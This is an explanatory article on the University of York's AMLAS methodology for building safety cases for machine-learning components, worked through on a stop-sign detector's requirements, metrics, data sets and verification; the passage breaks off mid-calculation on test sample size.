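# Safety Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems: The University of York's Methods

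## Safety cases and why machine learning is hard to fit into them

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York publishes free methods for arguing, with evidence, that a system containing machine learning is safe enough to use. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes the centre as a partnership between the university and a charity. The first method, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers a single learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the software that picks out road signs for a self-driving car. SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) followed in 2022 and covers the whole system, in this example the car. The University of York describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS, so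 that the component's safety case forms part of the system's safety case. Another method, PRAISE, addresses whether using the system is ethically acceptable. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines all three and adds a place for general-purpose models such as large language models.

York wrote this guidance for the engineers who build such systems and for the safety specialists and regulators who must approve them. Its central question is whether a written argument can justify putting a system into use when nobody has specified exactly how part of it should behave.

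### The vocabulary of acceptable risk

British defence contractors work to a definition of the safety case that other industries often borrow. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current issue of Defence Standard 00-56, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and must conclude that the product, service or system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The claim therefore covers one use in one place. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a factory or look after residents in a retirement home. The robot may be physically identical in both, but the hazards and the ways of controlling them differ.

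The ministry defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safety case does not have to show that harm is impossible.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of water on a staircase. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same water is a bigger risk on a busy hospital staircase than in a locked cellar. A safety requirement is a condition that a system or component must meet to keep its contribution to a hazard acceptable. For example, staff might have to mop up any spill within ten minutes. Someone could still slip in that time, and some of this residual risk will remain as long as people use the stairs.

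British law requires residual risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only by showing that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the test may therefore require a precaution that costs more than the benefit it brings. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. Between these extremes, HSE offers no formula and expects people to use judgement.

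The Ministry of Defence's standard divides risks into bands. If a risk is broadly acceptable, the contractor can rely on up-to-date codes and established good practice. If a risk is tolerable only when it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the contractor must go beyond good practice until the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The contractor must reduce an intolerable risk regardless of cost.

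In most workplaces the inspector's job is fairly easy, because it consists of comparing what a company does with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no such practice of its own, in which case HSE wants the company to follow whatever existing practice applies and reason from first principles about the rest. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that machine learning has no established safety practice and that developers vary widely in how they design it. With no settled rules to comply with, a developer has to make its own argument that the system is safe.

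### How British regulators moved from rules to goals

Regulators had already dealt with fast-changing technology in the nuclear industry. Habli and colleagues date the first adoption of safety cases to that industry in Britain in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate is slightly older, dating from 1959 according to *Licensing and regulatory control of thermal power reactors in the United Kingdom*. Under today's site licences, the Office for Nuclear Regulation still requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

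Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988. Lord Cullen's report led HSE to draft regulations requiring safety cases for offshore installations. Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's offshore safety division, described that work in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* and remarked that industry and government often notice the gaps in their controls only after a major accident. On the railways, safety cases followed the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. High-rise housing is the latest sector to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. *Preventing avoidable harm*, in Clinical Services Journal, lists the privatisation of the railways as another reason for the spread of safety cases.

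Regulators used to prescribe precautions, and companies had to show that they had taken them. Under the goal-based regimes that followed, the regulator states the outcome and the company argues that its own chosen means achieve it. Habli and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The people who develop and run a hazardous system are best placed to decide how to control it, and prescriptive standards tend to lag behind a fast-moving industry. Both reasons apply fairly strongly to machine learning. Critics of the approach cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 and the thin evidence that safety cases improve safety, but York's researchers inherited the approach and chose to extend it.

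### Drawing an argument in GSN

A long safety case is hard to check if its reasoning lies buried in prose. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way of drawing the reasoning instead. Researchers at York devised it in the early 1990s, under the influence of Stephen Toulmin's work on how arguments are built, and a community of users now maintains it through the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). (SCSC stands for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body.)

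Imagine a robot arm that packs boxes inside a cage. A very small argument for it needs five elements.

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The robot arm is acceptably safe for use in the packing hall |
| Context C1 | Rounded box | Layout and staffing of the packing hall |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument over each identified hazard |
| Goal G2 | Rectangle | The arm cannot strike a person who enters the cage |
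| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Test report for the gate switch that cuts the power |

A goal is a claim. G1 is the claim that the author wants the reader to accept, and C1 limits it to a particular hall. S1 describes how the author breaks G1 into smaller claims, here one for each hazard. G2 is one of these, and Sn1 points to the evidence for it. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and run down from G1 through S1 and G2 to Sn1. The arrow with a hollow head, from G1 to C1, means "in context of". The drawing may not contain loops, because a claim in a loop would support itself.

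The last two basic symbols are ovals, marked A for an assumption and J for a justification. Strategy S1 works only if the team has found every credible hazard, so the author should record that as an assumption. A justification might give the reason for choosing S1.

The working group says plainly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, but the drawing does give a reviewer something specific to challenge. A reviewer of the robot argument might ask what happens if a cleaner is already inside the cage when a colleague shuts the gate. The test of the switch does not cover that case, so either G2 needs more evidence or the designers need to add another sensor.

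### Filling in an argument pattern

The safety argument is much the same for most caged robots, so an author can replace the particulars with blanks to make an argument pattern that other teams can reuse. G1 becomes "{System} is acceptably safe for use in {operating context}", and G2 becomes "{Hazard} is acceptably controlled", with curly brackets marking the blanks. A solid ball on an arrow means that the user repeats the branch as many times as the system requires, and a hollow diamond under a claim means that somebody still has to supply support for it.

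Suppose an engineer applies the pattern to a trolley that delivers linen around a hospital. The engineer writes "linen trolley" and "wards 1 to 6, daytime" in the top goal, finds three hazards (hitting a patient, blocking a fire exit, trapping a hand in the lid), and draws a branch for each under the strategy. Each branch needs its own evidence. GSN users call this instantiating the pattern, and the engineer normally has to fill in every blank before delivering the argument.

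The risk is that someone fills in the blanks without thinking. Inge, Gardner and Brooking (2024), in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, warn against writing only that "documentation" controls a hazard. The safety case writer must name the documents and check that they contain the right details for that system. Paterson and colleagues also accept that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. They think explicit patterns can reduce this danger by showing which parts are general and which the user must supply. AMLAS consists largely of such patterns and instructions for producing the documents, data sets and test results that fill the blanks.

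### Learning from examples

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which developers give a computer examples with the right answers attached. Paterson and colleagues write the training set as

T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)

where each x is an input and each y is its label. For a road-sign classifier, x is an image and y is a category such as "stop" or "give way", usually assigned by a person. An image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel; a single high-definition frame has 1920 × 1080 × 3 of them, or about 6.2 million, so developers normally shrink or crop it first.

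The mathematical assumption is that some unknown function f, which nobody can write down, produced the labels, so that y = f(x). Training searches for another function, h, that approximates f. The developers choose a loss function, which measures how far h's answers are from the right ones. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the loss small.

The aim of training is generalisation, which means that h should also give good answers for inputs outside the training set. A model could achieve a small loss on the training set without generalising, by memorising the examples. A car's camera will almost never capture an image identical to one in the training set, so the safety of the classifier depends almost entirely on how h behaves on images that nobody had labelled at the time of training.

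### What no longer carries over

Conventional software assurance relies on a chain from hazard to written requirement to code to test. For the gate switch on a robot's cage, for example, designers can write the requirement "when the gate opens, cut the power within 200 milliseconds", and a programmer can implement it in a few lines of code. A reviewer can check the code against the requirement, and a tester can open the gate and time the response.

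A specification for recognising stop signs would have to describe, as lists of pixel values, how a sign looks when it is faded, tilted, half behind a branch, or lit by low sun through rain. Developers turn to machine learning because they cannot write such a specification. They collect images instead, and the data take the place of the detailed specification. McDermid and colleagues make the same point about objectives, which they say are "not directly defined" with machine learning.

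The Ministry of Defence's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for evidence that the safety requirements are valid, meaning that engineers derived them by thorough analysis and that they correspond to the system as built. It also calls for evidence that the system meets them. Both are harder to provide when the detail is in a data set rather than a written specification. A reader may well notice that a specification omits snow, but would probably miss its absence from a folder of 100,000 images without thinking to check for it. Paterson and colleagues point out that a vision system on open roads faces a range of inputs too large for anyone to supply in full, so a tester can only sample it.

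Machine learning also adds development steps that older assurance methods did not cover. Developers collect data, clean it, and often add altered copies of images to make the dataset more varied. They choose a type of model and its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training begins. A poor decision at any of these steps can lead to a dangerous mistake on the road, even when the code contains no fault for a reviewer to find.

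A good accuracy score is also not enough to show that a system is safe. The detector in Paterson and colleagues' example can miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed. It can confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. It can also recognise a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so that the car may stop on the main carriageway of a motorway because of a sign that applies only to traffic leaving it. An overall accuracy figure would count these errors together with harmless ones, and how much each matters depends on the vehicle and the road. For this reason, the York researchers keep claims about safety separate from claims about performance.

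Part of the difficulty comes from autonomy itself and would remain even with perfect data. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers for decades and has a good safety record, but barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the trains. A car has no such protection. McDermid and colleagues note that a person asked to drive from York to London fills in many unstated details, using an understanding of the world that a machine does not have. When a machine drives instead, its developers have to deal with those details in advance.

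York's papers differ in tone about how much of the older practice still applies. Paterson and colleagues call the established methods for assuring software "not applicable" to learned components, while McDermid and colleagues maintain that existing safety principles still hold for autonomous systems. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns the learned component and the second concerns the whole vehicle. Engineers still have to identify hazards for the vehicle and look for any failure that could cause an accident on its own. But within the learned component, they can no longer trace a written requirement to a checked piece of code.

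AMLAS replaces that route with six stages, which run alongside the component's development and contribute to a separate safety case for the component. It is meant for models that finish learning before they go into service, typically image classifiers and similar models, and not for large language models. The work starts with the safety requirements that engineers have already derived for the complete system.

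## Setting the scope and the safety requirements of a learned component

The six stages of AMLAS divide the work as follows.

| Stage | What the team does | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements fall to the component | Allocated safety requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | Restates them as properties that a tester can measure in a model | Machine-learning safety requirements, validation results |
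| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | Model, development log |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently of its development | Verification results |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the system and checks that it still meets its requirements | Integration test results |

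Safety engineers and machine-learning developers share this work. Each stage ends when they fill in an argument pattern, and the completed patterns make up the component's safety case. The 2021 guidance uses "shall" for the steps a team must take and presents the rest as notes and examples. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a prototype Microsoft Visio add-on that assembles the safety case as the team adds its documents.

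The results of any stage can require the team to return to an earlier one. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, verification shows that a model fails to meet a requirement under certain conditions, so the team reconsiders the requirement in stage 2 and collects more data in stage 3.

### Stage 1: what the system needs from the component

The team begins with four documents: the system's safety requirements, a description of its operating environment, a description of its architecture, and a description of the component's role and interfaces. For the self-driving car, the last document would record that the object detector receives frames from a video camera and passes labelled boxes to the tracking software. The team uses these documents to decide which safety requirements the component must meet. At this stage the requirements don't refer to any machine-learning technique or metric,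 so they would be the same for a detector programmed by hand.

Paterson and colleagues want safety engineers and developers to agree on the descriptions together, because an unstated assumption on either side could invalidate the safety case. Small details of the setting can matter. For example, Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity.

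The top claim in the stage 1 argument pattern, G1.1, is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. The allocated requirements and the three descriptions are context for this claim. Strategy S1.1 then divides the argument into two parts, one about the component's development and one about its deployment.

The pattern also contains an assumption, A1.1, that the system safety process has correctly identified the requirements allocated to the component. The component's safety case offers no evidence for this assumption. Hawkins and colleagues expect the full argument to appear in the safety case for the whole system. For example, if the car's engineers forgot about the hand-held stop boards that road workers use, the detector could meet all its requirements and the car could still drive into the roadworks. Clinical deployment of a decision-support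 system for prostate cancer similarly exposed hazards that the design-stage analysis had missed. To catch such gaps earlier, AMLAS requires the team to analyse how the model's outputs could fail and to report any new failure to the people responsible for the system's hazard analysis.

### How safe the component has to be

A safety requirement needs a target, and AMLAS leaves the choice to its users. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the new system with an existing one, following an existing standard, or asking stakeholders such as users and domain experts, who may draw on physics, law, ethics or past failures. Human performance is another common benchmark. For cancer screening, the benchmark would be the performance of experts reading the same X-rays, and for the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest that of "a careful and competent human driver".

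Society has mostly avoided putting numbers on such standards. It lets a qualified driver or clinician judge what is acceptable in each case and holds that person accountable. Hawkins and colleagues observe that when a machine takes over the judgement, somebody has to interpret the standard at the design stage.

The target for the component also depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a car may miss at most one stop sign in 10,000, and it has both a camera-based detector and a map of stop signs. If the map supplies 99 of every 100 signs that the detector misses, the detector only has to find 99 signs in 100. This works only if the two fail independently. A temporary sign at roadworks, for example, will be missing from the map and may also look unlike the signs in the detector's training data.

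A human supervisor can likewise reduce the performance required of the component. A screening tool, for example, can be less accurate if an independent clinician checks its results. But people tend to trust automated output too readily (automation bias), so Hawkins and colleagues want the team to allow for this when setting the requirement.

### Three requirements for a stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues derive the detector's requirements in several steps. They start with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs it will pass in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera photographs each sign many times, so the next step is to work out how many of those frames the detector must get right for the car to respond safely. They also consider how far away the car must be when it recognises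 the sign, which depends on its top speed and its worst-case braking. The results are three requirements:

- **SR1:** the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** the probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

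SR2 is needed because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, and SR3 because a sign in the wrong place may seem to apply to the wrong road.

Paterson and colleagues do not publish the arithmetic behind the 80 metres, but two other studies show how much it depends on the meaning of comfortable braking. In a pedestrian-crossing example from Bosch and York, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, assume that a car can comfortably lose 20 km/h every second. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use a rate of about 7 km/h per second for their test vehicle. By the standard formula, a car travelling at 50 km/h would stop in about 17 metres at the first rate and 48 metres at the second. At 70 km/h and the gentler rate it would need 94 metres, so SR1 would be too weak. (These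 figures and the other calculations about the stop-sign detector in this section are illustrations, not York's results.)

### Missing one frame and missing one sign

SR1 can be read in two ways. At 50 km/h the car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, and a camera taking 30 frames a second captures about 173 frames of each sign. On one reading, the 95% applies to each sign separately, so the detector may miss 8 of those frames. Even if all 8 come in a row, the car travels less than 4 metres without a detection.

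A tester might instead pool the frames from all the signs. Twenty signs give 3,460 frames. A detector that finds nineteen of the signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth is right in exactly 95% of them, so it passes. The car may then drive through one stop sign in twenty, which no careful and competent driver does.

The phrase "any stop sign" fits the stricter reading better, but under that reading SR1 should also state the share of signs for which the detector may miss the 95% target, because no real detector will succeed in 95% of frames for every sign. The derivation started from such a figure, the acceptable probability of missing a single sign, but the final wording omits it.

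Pooling does more harm because misses tend to cluster, since whatever makes a sign hard to see in one frame is usually still there in the next. If misses were independent, a detector with a 5% chance of missing each frame would miss a given run of ten frames about once in ten trillion. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a lidar (laser ranging) detector that fails to detect a car for three time steps, probably because the car is distant and black surfaces absorb the laser light. Tracking software that treats misses as independent would cut its estimated probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11, while software that allows for persistent misses would cut it only to 0.875.

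SR2 has the same weakness. The car's other software could ignore false signs that briefly appear in a scattered 1% of frames. But if the car passed an advertising board every ten minutes and the detector mistook it for a stop sign in 173 consecutive frames, the car could brake for an imaginary sign six times an hour. Those errors would also make up just under 1% of all frames.

### Stage 2: requirements that a model can meet

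In stage 2 the team translates the allocated requirements into machine-learning safety requirements. For a pedestrian detector, "in their correct position" might become a position within 5 pixels of the true one in each frame. This is difficult because people have intentions for the component that nobody has written down, and a model needs explicit criteria. Hawkins and colleagues call this a "semantic gap". The practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reported trouble specifying requirements in advance, breaking them down and quantifying quality.

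The machine-learning safety requirements must cover performance and robustness, which is the model's ability to handle inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. They should also focus on the outputs that matter for safety rather than overall accuracy.

The team then checks that the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones. Domain experts can review the new requirements, or engineers can simulate a system whose component meets them exactly and observe how the system behaves.

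The argument pattern for stage 2 keeps this check separate from the testing of the model. Its top claim, G2.1, is that the development of the model satisfies the allocated safety requirements. Two claims support it:

- **G2.2:** the model satisfies the machine-learning safety requirements. The argument divides this into performance (G2.4) and robustness (G2.5), which the team must support with results from verification.
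- **G2.3:** the machine-learning safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones. The evidence comes from the expert review or the simulation.

A model could pass every test under G2.2 and still be unsafe if G2.3 is false. The pattern therefore requires a written justification of the translation, J2.1, which must also identify any requirement that the team could not fully express for the model alone. For example, whether a model meets a deadline in milliseconds depends on the computer that runs it. The wider system safety process must address the parts of these requirements that the team could not express for the model.

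### What mean average precision measures

Paterson and colleagues translate all three requirements for the stop-sign detector into a single score. Their first machine-learning requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) give the standard definitions behind this measure in *EPSM*.

The detector draws a box around each sign it finds, and the tester compares the box with one that a person has drawn. The intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not touch. A detection usually counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7. The tester can then calculate two ratios:

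precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all real signs

The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and developers choose how much confidence to demand. A lower cut-off generally finds more signs but raises more false alarms. Plotting precision P against recall R for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision:

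AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

The mAP is the mean of this figure over all object classes. Stop signs are a single class, so the two are the same here.

MLR1 does not specify an IoU threshold or a method for calculating the area. Both affect the score, and according to *USC* (2022), surveys have found more than ten variants of the calculation.

The second requirement, MLR2, covers robustness. The detector must keep its mAP of 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations. Snow is not included, and the team must justify its choice of conditions in the safety case.

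### One score for three requirements

Paterson and colleagues argue that mAP gives a weighted assessment of SR1, SR2 and SR3 because it reflects recall, precision and the accuracy of the bounding boxes. But the three requirements are separate limits, and in a weighted score a strong result on one can offset a failure to meet another.

A detector could find the sign in 90% of frames, never raise a false alarm, and miss the sign in the remaining 10% however low the cut-off. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and zero beyond that, so its average precision would be 0.90. It would meet MLR1 but miss twice as many frames as SR1 allows.

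False alarms raise a different problem, because precision depends on how common stop signs are in the test set. Suppose a detector finds signs in 95% of the frames that contain one and reports a false sign in 1% of the frames that do not. Its precision is 0.99 if half of 10,000 test frames contain a sign, but 0.66 if only 200 do, which is closer to ordinary driving. SR2 limits false alarms per frame, which mAP does not measure directly.

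SR3 is the hardest to capture, because IoU compares boxes in an image and SR3 is stated in metres. An IoU threshold of 0.5 is more than strict enough for sideways errors. If the sign is 75 cm wide and the box is the right size, the box can be at most 25 cm off. But the same threshold allows large errors in distance, because a box with sides 29% too short still has an IoU of about 0.5. If the car judged distance from the size of that box, it would place a sign 40 metres away at about 57 metres. A car with lidar or a stereo camera could avoid this error, but checking MLR1 would not show whether it had.

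Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs justifying. They propose calculating distances from the development images and showing that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3. This would show that detectors failing MLR1 also fail SR3, but to accept the safety argument, a reviewer needs to know the converse, that every detector failing SR3 will fail MLR1.

York's 2021 guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, warns that relying too heavily on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. Paterson and colleagues also say that a single threshold is rarely enough, and later in the same example they suggest choosing between candidate models by plotting SR1 against SR2. They list defining precise metrics as one of AMLAS's open questions. The example shows how the documents fit together, but a developer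 should not copy MLR1 into a real safety case.

Gamerdinger and colleagues show that an average score can stay high when a detector makes a dangerous error. In one of their simulated scenarios, a car approaches a junction and fails to detect a vehicle that is about to hit it from the left. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects. Their safety score, which accounts for the time to a collision and its likely severity, falls from 0.74 to 0.04. They designed their simulated sensors to produce such errors, and found that the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios.

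### Metrics that start from the hazard

The simplest improvement is to keep SR1, SR2 and SR3 as separate requirements and state how many signs, as well as how many frames, the detector may miss. Another option is to give more weight to dangerous objects. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) does this with a "safety-weighted recall".

Salay and colleagues go further and work back from the crash. They praise the Bosch and York pedestrian example but say it gives no general way to connect a vehicle's safety requirements to those of a component. In their case study, a car with a lidar detector that produces ten frames a second approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracking software drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and a further five frames without braking can cause a crash. The hazard therefore arises only if the detector misses the vehicle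 in at least 14 frames during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

Next they measured how often the detector missed a vehicle directly ahead. In ordinary scenes, it missed one in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. They raised this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error, which gives a probability of about 1 in 87,000 for 14 or more misses. In crowded scenes, the measured rate was lower, at 4.5%, but came from only 67 frames. Allowing for sampling error raised the rate to 11% and the probability to about 1 in 490. Crowded scenes made up under 5% of the total but contributed almost nine-tenths of the estimated misperception rate, largely because there was so little data on them. A team can respond by collecting more crowded scenes, a need that an overall mAP would not have shown.

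The calculation treats the misses as independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this is wrong for unusual-looking vehicles, which the detector may miss in every frame. If all the misses in ordinary scenes had involved such vehicles, the probability would be nearer 1 in 19 than 1 in 87,000.

A team can investigate clustering through simulation, one of the two ways to validate requirements in stage 2. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues connected the Apollo driving software to a simulator and made detected objects disappear at random. They could separately vary the share of time an object was missing and the average length of each gap. For the stop-sign detector, a team could hold the share at 5% and lengthen the gaps until the car failed to stop.

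The Bosch and York researchers had already written a requirement that deals with clustering. Within a video sequence, their detector may not miss any object in more than one frame in five, so good results on one pedestrian cannot make up for consistently missing another. But they had no software pipeline that could test this, so they reported the log-average miss rate, a standard benchmark that averages the share of pedestrians missed over a range of false-alarm rates. It was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels.

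## Gathering the evidence, from training data to deployment

Once the team has agreed on what the stop-sign detector must achieve, it has to show that a particular detector achieves it. The evidence comes from stages 3 to 6 of AMLAS, and each stage relies on the ones before it. For example, if the labels in the test data are wrong, a high test score is very weak evidence that the detector meets its requirements.

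### Stage 3: requirements for the data

Hawkins and colleagues want the data requirements to cover four properties from an earlier survey by York researchers and a scientist from Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research agency.

Relevance is how closely the data match the conditions in which the component will work. Training data for a model used in British hospitals, for instance, should not include images from X-ray machines that those hospitals do not use. Completeness is how fully the data cover the range of conditions in the safety requirements, such as every level of rain. Accuracy is how correctly the data are labelled and processed. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which an eye-disease model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. Balance is how the samples are spread across classes and other important features.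 DeepMind trained its model for predicting kidney failure on data from patients who were 93.6% men, so the model's reported accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy for women.

In the worked example by Paterson and colleagues, the team has five data requirements and a set of images from Germany that does not quite meet them.

| Property | Requirement | How the example deals with it |
|---|---|---|
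| Relevance | DR1: images represent those from the car's own camera | The camera was different, but had the same resolution and comparable performance |
| Relevance | DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | The team removes images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Accuracy | DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | Trained staff draw the boxes, and the team checks a random sample |
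| Balance | DR4: every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | DR5: images cover each viable combination of conditions | Heavy rain is too rare, so the team adds synthetic images |

Some of these answers need more support than the example gives. Traffic in Germany keeps to the right, so most signs stand on the right of the road, and a detector trained there might do worse with signs on the left. The team could mirror the images, but that would reverse the word "STOP". Merging the wildlife warnings is harmless only if the car should respond to all of them the same way.

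The synthetic rain carries a bigger risk, because a program that adds rain to a dry photograph relies on assumptions about how rain looks. If the same program supplies the heavy rain for both training and testing, the detector could learn to cope with artificial streaks and still fail in a real downpour. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to identify where a simulation departs from reality and show that the differences do not matter for safety. The simplest way to do this would be to test the detector on photographs taken in real heavy rain.

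### Counting the combinations

DR5 is the hardest requirement to meet, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Multiplying the levels of the six conditions in the robustness requirement, MLR2, gives the total:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

Adding four levels of snow would raise the total to 6,912. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration, which together make 16,856 combinations.

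The word "viable" in DR5 lets the team leave out combinations that cannot occur. If glare comes only from the sun, for example, the team does not need images with both glare and darkness, but 1,296 combinations remain.

Counting the images for each condition separately can miss gaps. A data set can contain thousands of foggy images and thousands of damaged signs but no damaged sign in fog. A systematic check of combinations would reveal, for instance, that the data include no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have such gaps, but they expect the team to list them and explain why the system is safe despite them.

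### Keeping three data sets apart

The team needs three separate data sets. Developers train and tune their models on the development data, then compare the finished candidates on the internal test data. They never see the verification data, which other people gather to try to make the model fail.

The secrecy matters because a developer can fix a single failure without fixing its cause. If the detector misses a sign behind a branch, the developer can add that photograph to the training data. The detector will then probably get that photograph right, but it may be no better at finding other signs behind branches.

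The car's camera takes many frames of each sign, so if the team splits the frames at random, nearly identical pictures of the same sign will end up in all three sets. This can also defeat the purpose of having separate sets. It is safer to put all the frames from a journey in the same set.

The argument pattern for this stage claims that the data are sufficient (G3.1) and supports this with two further claims:

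- **G3.2:** the data requirements make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. A written justification supports this claim.
- **G3.3:** the data meet those requirements. The evidence is a set of validation results for each of the four properties.

G3.2 says only "possible" because good data cannot guarantee a good model.

### Stage 4: training and choosing a model

The developers record each important decision in a development log. In the example, they choose YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used object detector, and start with parameters from a network trained for an autonomous truck. This reuse, called transfer learning, saves time and computing power. The developers should explain in the log why parameters learned for the truck are relevant to the car, since a truck's camera may sit much higher above the road.

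Hawkins and colleagues expect the log to be specific. It might record that training stopped after the loss had stayed level for ten iterations, to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data). When a model fails its internal tests, the log can help developers work out what to change. If most of the errors occur in bright sunlight, they may need to return to stage 3 and collect more sunny images.

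Training involves chance, so repeating it produces different models, several of which may meet the requirements. Suppose three candidates have these results:

| Candidate | Frames in which it misses a sign | Frames in which it reports a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.8% |
| B | 4% | 0.2% |
| C | 4.5% | 0.5% |

All three candidates meet the limits of 5% for missed signs and 1% for false ones. The developers can reject C, because B is better on both measures. A and B are Pareto optimal, meaning no other candidate beats either on one measure without doing worse on the other.

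The choice between A and B depends on how each error affects the car. A is better if a few missed frames could delay braking at a junction. B may be better on a fast road, where braking for a sign that isn't there is especially dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues note that the right trade-off may change as a vehicle moves from the countryside into a town.

When a team chooses the highest-scoring of dozens of models, that model's score on the internal test images is likely to be slightly too high, because part of its lead is probably luck. The team therefore needs fresh data to measure the model's actual performance.

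The stage 4 pattern is an argument that the development of the model is sufficient (G4.1). Internal test results support one branch. The other branch is the claim that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were all appropriate, and the evidence for all three is the development log. Since the developers write the log, a reviewer should treat it as an explanation of their choices and look elsewhere for proof that the choices worked.

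### Stage 5: trying to make the model fail

AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every machine-learning safety requirement. The more critical the model, the more independent its verifiers must be from its developers. Separate data may be enough for a low-risk component, but a more critical one may need a separate team or even a separate organisation. The verifiers also log how they prevented the developers from seeing the verification data.

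Verification data should be realistic but deliberately difficult. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images from the extremes of each range of conditions. They also add combinations of conditions that trouble human drivers or earlier autonomous vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Unlike the development data, the verification data does not have to be balanced or complete.

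Difficult images help the team find weaknesses, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the detector will fail on the road, because a detector that fails on 3% of them may fail on far fewer ordinary frames. To check whether the detector meets a requirement about rates, such as the 1% limit on false signs, the team also needs a random sample of normal driving.

### How many frames are enough

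AMLAS leaves the size of that sample to its users, but standard statistics give a minimum. Suppose the testers choose n independent frames that contain no stop sign, and the detector raises no false alarm in any of them. If its true error rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, that probability must be no more than 5%:

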